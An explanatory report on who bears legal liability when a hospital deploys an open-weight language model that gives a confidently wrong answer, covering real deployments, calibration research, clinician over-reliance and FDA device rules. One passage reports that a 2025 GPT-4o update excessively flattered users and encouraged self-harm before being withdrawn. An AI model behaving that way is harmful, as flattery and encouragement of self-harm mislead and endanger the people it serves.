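# Who is liable when a hospital deploys an open-weight model that gives a confidently wrong answer

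## What does it mean for a hospital to deploy an open-weight model?

Large language models are programs that generate text, and hospitals use them to summarise patient records, draft letters and answer clinicians' questions. Some are open-weight, meaning that the organisation that trained the model has published its parameters and anyone can download and run them, subject to a licence. A hospital that deploys an open-weight model does much of the work that a software supplier would otherwise do. If the model gives a wrong answer and a patient comes to harm, liability may fall on the clinician, the hospital, whoever adapted the model, or the organisation that first trained it. Who is liable depends on medical device regulation, rules on artificial intelligence, malpractice law and product liability law, which differ between the United States and the European Union.

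### Weights, fine-tuning and local deployment

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often hundreds of billions of them. They determine what text the model produces from a given input. After training, they are a large file that anyone who has it can copy. Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026) report in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* that the published files of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, take up 595 gigabytes.

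The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes a scale of openness that runs from fully private models to publication of weights, data and code. Hosted models fall in between. The customer sends a question over the internet, and the model answers it on computers the vendor controls. The weights stay on those computers, though some vendors let customers fine-tune the model. With an open-weight model, the customer receives the file containing the weights. Such a model is not necessarily fully open source. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with restrictive licence conditions and without the training code.

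Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data, usually to fit it to a particular task. This changes the weights, so the result is in effect a new model, which may behave in ways the original developer never tested. Hospitals have plenty of suitable text. The project in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model* used 14,479 physician letters from a hospital's own files to train Llama 3 in the style and content of its radiation oncology letters. A hospital can also leave the weights unchanged and use other software that searches the patient's record for passages and adds them to each question. A wrong answer may then come from the weights or from a search that missed the relevant document.

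Local deployment means running the model on the hospital's own servers, and the weights are only one part of what that requires. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how the radiology and research computing departments at University Hospital Bonn put together a server with eight graphics processors, a program to run the model, a chat interface, login controls, and firewall rules to stop patient data from leaving.

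### Who controls the model

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the hospital's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Control of versions | The vendor, within the terms of the contract | The hospital |
| Logs | Usually the vendor, sometimes the hospital as well | The hospital |
| Correction of faults | The vendor, for all customers at once | The hospital, for its own copy |
| Signed contract | With the vendor or a reseller | Often none, only a licence that comes with the download |

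Sheba Medical Center in Israel chose a hosted model in July 2026, when it signed OpenAI's first international hospital deal for ChatGPT for Healthcare (Pennic, *Sheba Medical Center Partners with OpenAI*, 2026). Another company may also act as an intermediary between the hospital and the developer. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* assessed a tool at UC San Diego Health that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but the hospital introduced it with Epic, a supplier of electronic health records.

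A downloaded model stays the same until the hospital changes it, whereas the vendor of a hosted model decides when to replace it. A hospital that downloads a model therefore has to keep track of versions itself. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, keeps a formal version register so that staff can trace a response to the build that produced it (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, 2025). Each new version has to pass a set of medical exam questions and internal tasks, and selected physicians then try it before everyone else gets it. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Michelle Mello, a professor of law and medicine at Stanford, urged hospitals to keep this kind of record.

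Logs also matter because they may be the only evidence of what the model told the doctor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company hosting its own model can monitor how customers use it, whereas nobody can centrally monitor the copies of an open-weight model. At Bonn, the chat histories and server logs became the hospital's own data, and the data protection officer capped chat storage at 30 days. The cap protects privacy, but it also means that a patient's lawyer who asks for the conversation six months later may find nothing unless the doctor copied the answer into the record.

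The difference is clearest when someone discovers a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month from one platform and which the company cannot recall. Download sites can remove a model, but copies on private servers remain, and the developer cannot make their owners install a correction. Correcting the original model also doesn't fix the versions others have fine-tuned from it, because each fine-tuner would have to repeat its training on the new weights. The hospital can block a type of question or switch off its copy the same day, provided it learns of the problem.

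In 2024, Mello advised hospitals to use their contracts to make developers carry a fair share of the liability, saying that hospitals were in a strong position to bargain because many vendors wanted to sell. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model has nobody to bargain with. It accepts a licence, such as Meta's for Llama 3.2, which supplies the model and its output "as is". The hospital can pay a firm to adapt or maintain the model, and it then has a contract with that firm, but still none with the original developer.

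### Hospitals that run open-weight models

Nearly all hospitals that have published accounts of such deployments start by discussing privacy. Nowak and colleagues at Bonn wanted to process patient data without sending it outside the hospital network. They also hoped to save money on commercial subscriptions, such as licences for dictation software. In a one-week pilot in July 2025, 22 radiologists used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, for ten set tasks. Three of the 16 who used it to draft conclusions from imaging findings noticed a critical error, meaning one that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected. None of those who used it to translate text or simplify reports for patients noticed one. The sample was small, and the results depend on users spotting the errors themselves. The platform is now an official service in a hospital with over 10,000 employees.

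Saint-Luc hospital in Brussels built Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, into its electronic health record. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it. Users mostly wanted information from the record, summaries or help with notes, but 1,643 conversations (11%) concerned clinical decisions. Griot and colleagues say the hospital ran the model itself to protect privacy and because vendors' services did not allow the customisation and validation it considered necessary. The server cost $400,000, an expense shared with other projects, and they estimate that a hospital using a smaller model could spend less than $50,000.

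Severance Hospital in Seoul has the longest documented chain of adaptation. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project team started from a version of Meta's Llama 3 that the Korean company Saltlux had trained further on Korean text. Working outside the hospital, the team trained that version on 90 gigabytes of medical material. They then tuned it inside the hospital on 300 worked examples each of emergency discharge summaries and pre-anaesthesia assessments. The system went into routine use in November 2024, and the project cost no more than $1.5 million. Korean rules require medical records to stay on domestic servers, which ruled out foreign services such as ChatGPT. The hospital shares ownership of the final model with a company, PHI Digital Healthcare. It did not use the model for passages that call for medical judgement,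 such as advice on premedication, because the team thought them too risky.

Running a model locally gives a hospital more control, but the radiology study *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* notes that local models need substantial infrastructure. The open-weight models it tested also did worse than OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.3 Chat. Hospitals are nevertheless moving to larger open-weight models. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has run Kimi K2.6 on a single server in its closed network since 14 September 2026, although Enda and colleagues have not yet connected it to the health record.

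### The anticoagulant case

In a hypothetical case, a technology company trains a general-purpose language model and releases the weights for free. A small firm fine-tunes the model on medical text and republishes it. A hospital downloads the firm's version, fine-tunes it again on its own records and offers it to its doctors as an assistant. The hospital has signed no agreement with either company.

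A doctor asks the assistant what dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, to give a patient. The software sends the model the question and the patient's record, which includes test results showing poor kidney function. The kidneys clear many anticoagulants from the body, so this patient may need a smaller dose. The model recommends the full dose without a caveat. The doctor gives that dose, and the patient suffers a serious bleed.

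The technology company is the developer, and the small firm is a fine-tuner. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the model in care, and it is also a fine-tuner because it trained the model on its own records. The answer was confidently wrong because it was unsafe and gave no warning that it might be unsafe. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Real deployments come close to these facts. One physician in the Brussels pilot complained that the assistant seemed to confuse preventive with therapeutic anticoagulation, which call for different doses. Nobody knows how many similar errors went unreported, because users rated under 6% of the answers in the pilot and under 1% once the whole hospital had access. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 of China's top 100 hospitals.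 The hospitals listed treatment and medication recommendations as a use for 23 of the deployments. They mentioned an assessment before deployment for only 21 of the 58, though some may have tested their systems without announcing it.

### Regulation, compensation and contract

The bleed may have three kinds of legal consequence, which are easy to confuse because they involve the same people and facts.

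Companies and hospitals owe regulatory duties to the state. An authority may require them to register a device, test it, keep records or report accidents, and may impose a fine or order the product off the market. They can breach these duties without injuring anyone, and an injured patient normally receives nothing from the fine. An organisation's duties depend largely on its legal category. Saint-Luc notified the Belgian medicines agency of its assistant as a medical device made in-house. Bonn's compliance department concluded that the hospital was a deployer under the EU AI Act, not a provider. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

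Civil liability is owed to the patient, who can sue for compensation without having a contract with the defendant. Whether the defendant complied with regulations may affect the case, but usually does not decide it alone. The most common ground is negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or organisation would take in the circumstances, and so harming someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. The patient might argue that the doctor should have checked the kidney results, or that the hospital should have tested the assistant on dosing questions before letting doctors rely on it. Under strict product liability, the manufacturer of a defective product must pay for the harm the defect causes, even if nobody was careless. It is harder to say whether model weights on a download site count as a product, and who their manufacturer would be after two rounds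 of fine-tuning.

Under either ground, the patient must also prove that the carelessness or defect caused the injury, and that the link between them is close enough for the law to attach responsibility. People on the correct dose of an anticoagulant sometimes bleed too, so the patient would need evidence that the smaller dose would probably have prevented this bleed. The doctor's own decision also came between the model's answer and the injury. If the claim is against one of the companies, someone has to establish where the fault entered the model. Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains make this kind of accountability harder to determine. Mello suggests that a poor but opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to explain, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm.

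Open weights help somewhat with that last problem. If the hospital has kept its version and a log of the question, experts can ask the developer's original, the firm's version and the hospital's version the same question and see where the dangerous answer first appears. The test would not be conclusive, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. But it may be impossible with a hosted model that the vendor has since withdrawn.

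A hospital that has compensated a patient may try to recover the money through a contract claim against a supplier that promised a certain level of performance or agreed to cover such losses. That promise generally doesn't change the patient's rights, because the patient never agreed to it. In the anticoagulant case, no supplier made the hospital such a promise. If a court orders the hospital to pay, then to recover any of the money the hospital will have to rely on the licences it accepted with the download, or on the rules that let one liable party demand a share from another.

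## How often are medical language models confidently wrong?

Negligence in the anticoagulant case depends partly on what the doctor, the hospital and the two companies could have foreseen or could have discovered with reasonable effort. Researchers have measured how often language models give wrong medical answers with high confidence, and how often doctors act on them. In one set of tests, between 3% and 50% of answers were both wrong and confident, depending on the model.

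### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

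ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total number of answers.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20, and if these are the only answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) is also 0.20. A doctor who trusted the 90% figure would expect 10 errors and get 30. Now suppose the model also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence, and 180 of them are right. Confidence matches accuracy in that group, so the overall ECE falls to 0.05, even though the high-confidence answers are still just as unreliable.

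A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer has a perfect ECE of zero, but its confidence scores don't help a doctor decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

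### Estimating the doubt behind an answer

The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask the model, which is possible whether it is hosted or downloaded, but the answers are unreliable. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, six of them open-weight, on 2,522 US medical licensing exam questions and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The typical score was between 90 and 100 for every model. For Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

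A second method measures confidence from the model's token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, software can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D just before the model writes its answer. Probabilities spread over several letters indicate low confidence. Measured this way, Llama 3.1-70B's confidence had an AUROC of 0.84. At the best cut-off, 10% of its wrong answers were still classed as confident, compared with 72% at the best cut-off for stated confidence. However, a third of its right answers also fell below that cut-off. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same questions they used to measure performance, so a hospital would probably get somewhat worse results.

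Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read these probabilities, but the vendor of a hosted model decides whether to reveal them. In 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models because their vendors did not reveal the probabilities. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) left OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of its study for the same reason.

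Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the answer is a paragraph, because a model can express the same advice in many ways. A third method avoids this by repeating the same question, with some randomness in the output, and measuring how much the answers disagree in meaning. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared several methods on ten open-weight models and 1,810 clinical questions. Sampling ten answers per question gave the best results overall, even with a model of only three billion parameters, but it takes about ten times as much computing. For models that write out their reasoning, a method that uses less computing worked almost as well. It measures the length of the reasoning and counts the self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in it.

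In the anticoagulant case, the hospital's software could have queried the model for the dose ten times. If seven answers had recommended the full dose and three a reduced one, the disagreement would have been a warning. The answer would have looked certain if all ten had recommended the full dose.

A hospital can use any of these scores to decide when the model should abstain, or decline to answer. The hospital runs the model on questions with known answers and records each score and whether the answer was right. It then finds the score above which the error rate is tolerable, and sets the software to withhold answers that score lower. This can mean withholding most answers. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 2,816 English exam questions. The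 model got 43.9% wrong overall, and 9.8% wrong among the fifth of questions on which it was most confident. A hospital that wanted an error rate below 10% would therefore have had to withhold about four answers in five.

A related technique, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A set with one answer suggests confidence, and a larger set is a reason to refer the question to a person. Mariya's sets for Qwen reached the 90% target but contained 2.5 of the four options on average, and a quarter contained all four. The 90% rate is an average over all questions, and it holds only if future questions resemble those used to calibrate the method. A hospital that calibrates it on exam questions has no guarantee of the same rate on questions from its wards.

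A hospital with access to the probabilities can also correct them. In temperature scaling, software divides the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of questions with known answers. This cut Qwen's ECE from 0.386 to 0.068. The answers didn't change, so the model was wrong just as often, but its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Mariya ran the models on one graphics processor with 15 gigabytes of memory, far less than a hospital needs to run a large model, so a hospital would have difficulty arguing that such a check was too expensive.

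### Error rates on medical questions

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct count of confidently wrong answers. The researchers gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, asked each model for its confidence, and counted the wrong answers with a stated confidence above 80%. They then replaced the right answer to each question with "insufficient information" to see whether the models would choose it.

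| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | Wrong and confident | Chose "insufficient information" when the right answer was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3-8B (open-weight) | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B (open-weight) | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% |

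Llama was right almost as often as GPT-4o. Nearly all of Mistral's errors were confident. When the right answer was missing, GPT-5 seldom abstained but lowered its confidence, and 18.6% of its answers were wrong and confident, compared with 82.8% of Llama's. Adding a warning to the question that information might be insufficient and an instruction to answer cautiously barely changed any model's confidence, so a hospital can't rely on telling the model to be careful.

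The two open-weight models in this comparison were small, and the researchers had compressed them, so the gap may have little to do with openness. Hosted models have the problem too. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six hosted models on 2,000 questions each. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated. Averaged over the models, the error was 0.041 on questions about skin and 0.141 on social and preventive medicine, so a model's overall error can understate its error in a particular specialty.

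*Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025), an older test of commercial, open and compressed models, found that the models made more mistakes as the questions got harder, but their stated confidence stayed about the same. This matters more to a doctor than any average, because doctors are most likely to ask for help with hard questions, where the models' stated confidence is furthest from their actual accuracy.

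Models can abstain better when the software gives them that option. Machcha and colleagues tested open and closed models on two sets of medical exam questions. Adding an explicit option to abstain raised the models' measured uncertainty much more than deleting key details from the question. Larger models and more elaborate instructions brought little improvement.

Bentegeac and colleagues, like Testoni and Calixto, tested open-weight models with up to about 70 billion parameters, but the hospitals in Brussels and Hokkaido run much larger ones. Larger models were generally better calibrated in both studies, so the newest ones may well do better than the table suggests. Small models, which a hospital might choose to save money, had the worst record as a group.

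### The effect of fine-tuning and compression

Evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning a model on medical text makes it more reliable. Testoni and Calixto found that biomedical models often appeared overconfident. One of them, OpenBioLLM-70B, had the highest accuracy on questions about procedures but also the worst calibration on them. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers models that interpret medical images, reports an average expected calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 44% for a medical model and 28% for a general one. Those two models had different origins, however, so fine-tuning may not explain the difference. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) reports that medical models were better calibrated than general ones, though still not well calibrated.

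Comparing a fine-tuned model with a general model from the same family is more informative. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a medical version of it on two tasks involving medical jargon. The original was more accurate on both, and the two models differed sharply in calibration. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared three such pairs, using another language model to grade the answers. Medical training left the overall level of risk about the same but changed its form. In the models further trained on biomedical literature, some risks became rarer, such as mentions of high-risk drugs, but overconfident assertion became more severe. A model trained on selected clinical conversations did not show this shift. The choice of training text therefore seems to matter more than whether a model is labeled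 medical.

One possible cause of overconfidence is fine-tuning a model on material it already knows. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) proposes this explanation and describes a training method that treats familiar and unfamiliar examples differently. The method improved calibration without making the finished model slower or less accurate, so a fine-tuner can reduce overconfidence during training as well as measure it afterwards.

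Hospitals often compress a model to fit on cheaper hardware by quantising it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 4-bit quantisation raised Mistral-7B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.15 to 0.26 on a clinical classification task. Earlier work summarised in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found the greatest damage on questions where the full model was already unsure. However, *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found only small changes in average confidence for most models, and *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) found that the effect varied with the model and the wording of the prompt.

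Nobody can predict from these results whether a particular change will make a particular model worse. The developer's published test results describe the model it released. In the anticoagulant case, that model was then fine-tuned twice, and only the hospital could test the final version.

### Exam questions and hospital questions

Most of these figures come from exams. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, leaves out most of the irrelevant ones and offers a few options, one of them correct. In a hospital, a doctor types a question in free text, and the software adds a patient record that may be long, incomplete or contradictory. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review from September 2026, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration, and that exam scores are weak evidence of how models handle incomplete or noisy data.

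The available comparisons suggest that models do worse outside multiple-choice exams. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, confidence exceeded accuracy by a wider margin when the model had to write an answer than when it could choose from fixed options. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested models on published multiple-choice dermatology questions and on free-text questions from case reports that appeared after the models' training. GPT-5 scored 92.7% on the first set and 77.1% on the second. Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, fell from 76.9% to 37.5%. It is not known how much of the drop is due to the change of format.

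There is some evidence the other way. M3 Global Research summarises a Harvard study in which OpenAI's o1-preview worked on cases that included the charts of 76 real emergency patients. It gave the right diagnosis, or something close, about 80% of the time, and did better than the clinicians in the study. But a model can be more accurate than doctors and still give no sign of which answers are wrong. Exams also leave out many hospital uses, such as finding a result in a record. For questions that call for clinical judgement, exam results are more likely to understate the rate of confident errors than to overstate it.

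### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

A confidently wrong answer would do little harm if doctors reliably caught the error. Several experiments have tested whether they do by deliberately showing clinicians wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice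 may have been larger.

Chanda and colleagues used an open-weight model, Llama 4 Scout, with software that searched medical literature and cited sources. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw the model's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions the physician had been right and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer. Physicians did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. A hospital assistant that quotes passages from the patient's record may have a similar effect, though the researchers did not test this.

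Clinicians differ in how easily wrong AI advice sways them. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their correct decision in 85.6% of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong, but they accepted good advice in only 10% of the cases where it would have corrected them. Radiologists were more easily swayed in an older mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system.

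In three studies, showing users the AI's confidence did not reliably protect them from its errors. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis with 28 health professionals. Low confidence scores made them slower and more cautious. High scores made them trust the system too much, and their accuracy fell. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues showed 94 radiographers and students an AI diagnosis of X-rays with a percentage confidence. This generally improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a very small study in which five experts saw uncertainty scores beside the AI's classification of blood cells and still agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses.

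None of these three experiments used a language model, and none isolates the effect of a well-calibrated confidence figure. They do point to a basic problem with confidence displays. A display can warn the doctor when the model is unsure, but when the model is confidently wrong, the display shows a high number, which makes the error more persuasive. If the assistant in the anticoagulant case had displayed "95%", the doctor would probably have been less likely to check the kidney results.

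Doctors may also assume that someone has tested the tool. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The researchers had not told the physicians whether the AI had been validated, and thought the physicians probably believed it had been. A hospital that puts an assistant into its own record system encourages the same belief.

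### What a hospital could detect before use

By the time of the anticoagulant case, anyone deploying a medical language model could have known that such models make confident errors and that doctors sometimes follow them. Whether the hospital could have found this particular fault is a separate question.

A hospital pharmacist could easily test whether a model ignores kidney results by writing pairs of questions that are identical except for those results, then checking that the recommended dose changes when it should. If the model failed on 5% of such pairs, a test of 100 pairs would reveal at least one failure more than 99% of the time. The test has to use the version that doctors will use, after fine-tuning and compression and with the record search switched on, because any of these can introduce the fault.

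Testing can miss rare faults. If a model answers 300 questions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. A test of that size would miss a fault that affects one question in 1,000 about three times out of four. If the dangerous answer appeared only with an unusual combination of drug, age and test results, a careful hospital could easily have missed it. Monitoring the model's uncertainty during use would catch some of these cases, but not those in which the model consistently assigns a high probability to the same wrong dose.

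After launch, the hospital can't count on its doctors to report errors the test missed, given how few answers users rated at Saint-Luc. To find errors in routine use, it would have to regularly sample answers from its logs and have a pharmacist or doctor check them against the records.

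## When is the model a medical device in the United States?

US regulators' power to require testing of the assistant before doctors used it depends first on whether it is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, decides this based on what the software is for. Congress has exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. A tool that recommends a single dose is a borderline case for that exemption, and the law is unclear about hospitals that build such tools for their own use.

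### Intended use

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device broadly enough to include products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software can meet this definition without being part of any physical equipment. The FDA judges intended use from what the maker says about the product and how the maker designed and supplies it. The same weights can therefore be a device for one organisation but not for another.

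In the anticoagulant case, the technology company released a general-purpose model. If it made no medical claims, it probably did not make a device. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the FDA does not regulate a technology as a device merely because it includes AI. The small firm is more likely to have made one because it trained the model on medical text. Its download page would be evidence of its purpose, whether the page recommended the model for choosing treatments or offered it only for research. The hospital had the clearest medical purpose of the three because it connected the model to patients' records and offered it to doctors for use in care.

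The FDA looks at each function of a product separately. An assistant that drafts letters, summarises records and recommends doses has at least three functions, and perhaps only the last is a device. Calling it a general assistant would not help the hospital much if the hospital expected doctors to ask about doses. Hall Render advises companies to consider the answers a tool will realistically give, as well as its stated purpose. A hospital that reads its logs will know whether doctors use the tool for clinical decisions, as some did at Saint-Luc.

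### What device status requires

The FDA divides devices into three classes, from low risk (Class I) to high risk (Class III). Most Class I devices can go on sale without review. For most Class II devices, the manufacturer must file a 510(k) notification showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. If there is no comparable product and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route, which usually requires clinical data.

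The manufacturer must also run a quality management system, with written design requirements, tests against those requirements, and procedures for handling changes and complaints. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that a design change triggers new checks. Fine-tuning the model again would count as a design change for the hospital.

Device status also brings a duty to report injuries. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. If the assistant is a device, the bleed may require a report. If it is not, these duties don't apply, and other hospitals that downloaded the firm's version may never hear of the error.

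Few language models have been through this process. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but MedTech Dive reports that most of them do not use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, cites a product from the company UpDoc that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in December 2025. MedTech Dive therefore slightly overstated the case when it wrote in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. UpDoc's product converses with the user, but it relies on a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises, whereas in the anticoagulant case the language model itself chose the dose.

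### The four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some clinical decision support out of the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. The guidance is not binding, so a court could read the statute differently. A function is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test instrument, or a pattern of measurements.
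2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The assistant probably meets the first criterion. It read kidney results that a laboratory had already produced, and the FDA regards a single laboratory result in a health record as medical information, not as a signal. Repeated results are harder to classify. The FDA considers software that estimates the size of a heart attack from several blood tests over 24 hours to be a device, because it analyses a pattern. But one of the FDA's examples of exempt software interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for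 intravenous fluids. Daily kidney results look more like the second example. If the hospital later let the assistant read scans or heart traces, that function would fail this criterion.

The patient's record also satisfies the second criterion, but the information the model absorbed in training may not. The FDA expects general medical information to be independently checked, like that in published studies and guidelines. In the FDA's example, software that drafts a radiology report and suggests a diagnosis remains a device if it relies on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources. The guidance describes inputs to software but does not specify whether training text counts as one. A hospital whose software retrieves the current dosing guideline and gives it to the model is in a stronger position than one that relies on the weights alone.

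The third criterion excludes tools meant for patients. If the hospital offered the same assistant to patients through its website, any treatment advice would be a device function, although other FDA policies might relax the requirements. The guidance's example is an app that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. The FDA says that software also fails the third criterion if it gives a specific treatment output or directive. The assistant in the anticoagulant case appears to fail for this reason, because it recommended a single dose, even though its user was a doctor.

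### When only one recommendation is appropriate

The FDA makes an allowance for single recommendations. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the exemption in every other respect, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. This is enforcement discretion. The FDA illustrates it with pairs of similar tools, one inside the policy and one outside:

| Purpose | FDA does not intend to enforce | Device that the FDA would regulate |
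|---|---|---|
| Heart risk | Predicts future events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic pain | Recommends one for acute pain after an injury |
| Radiology report | Summarises the radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |
| Lung transplant | Estimates the risk of death at 90 days and one year | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |

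Whether the policy covers the anticoagulant answer depends on whether "clinically appropriate" describes the clinical question or the answer. The phrase more naturally describes the question, because the FDA's examples describe what a tool is designed to do, before anyone knows whether a particular answer is right. On that reading, a tool can stay within the policy even though some of its answers are wrong. If the phrase described the answer, the policy would not apply here, because the full dose was dangerous for this patient. A hospital would then learn whether it had needed FDA review only by checking each answer, and would lose the benefit of the policy whenever the tool made a mistake.

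This reading does not necessarily help the hospital, because a dosing question often has several reasonable answers. For a patient with poor kidney function, a doctor might reduce the dose or choose an anticoagulant that depends less on the kidneys. A tool that names one dose when there are other good options falls outside the policy as written. The FDA's examples are more permissive than its wording. One is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, even though doctors could often defend more than one drug there. The guidance does not define the phrase, so the point remains open.

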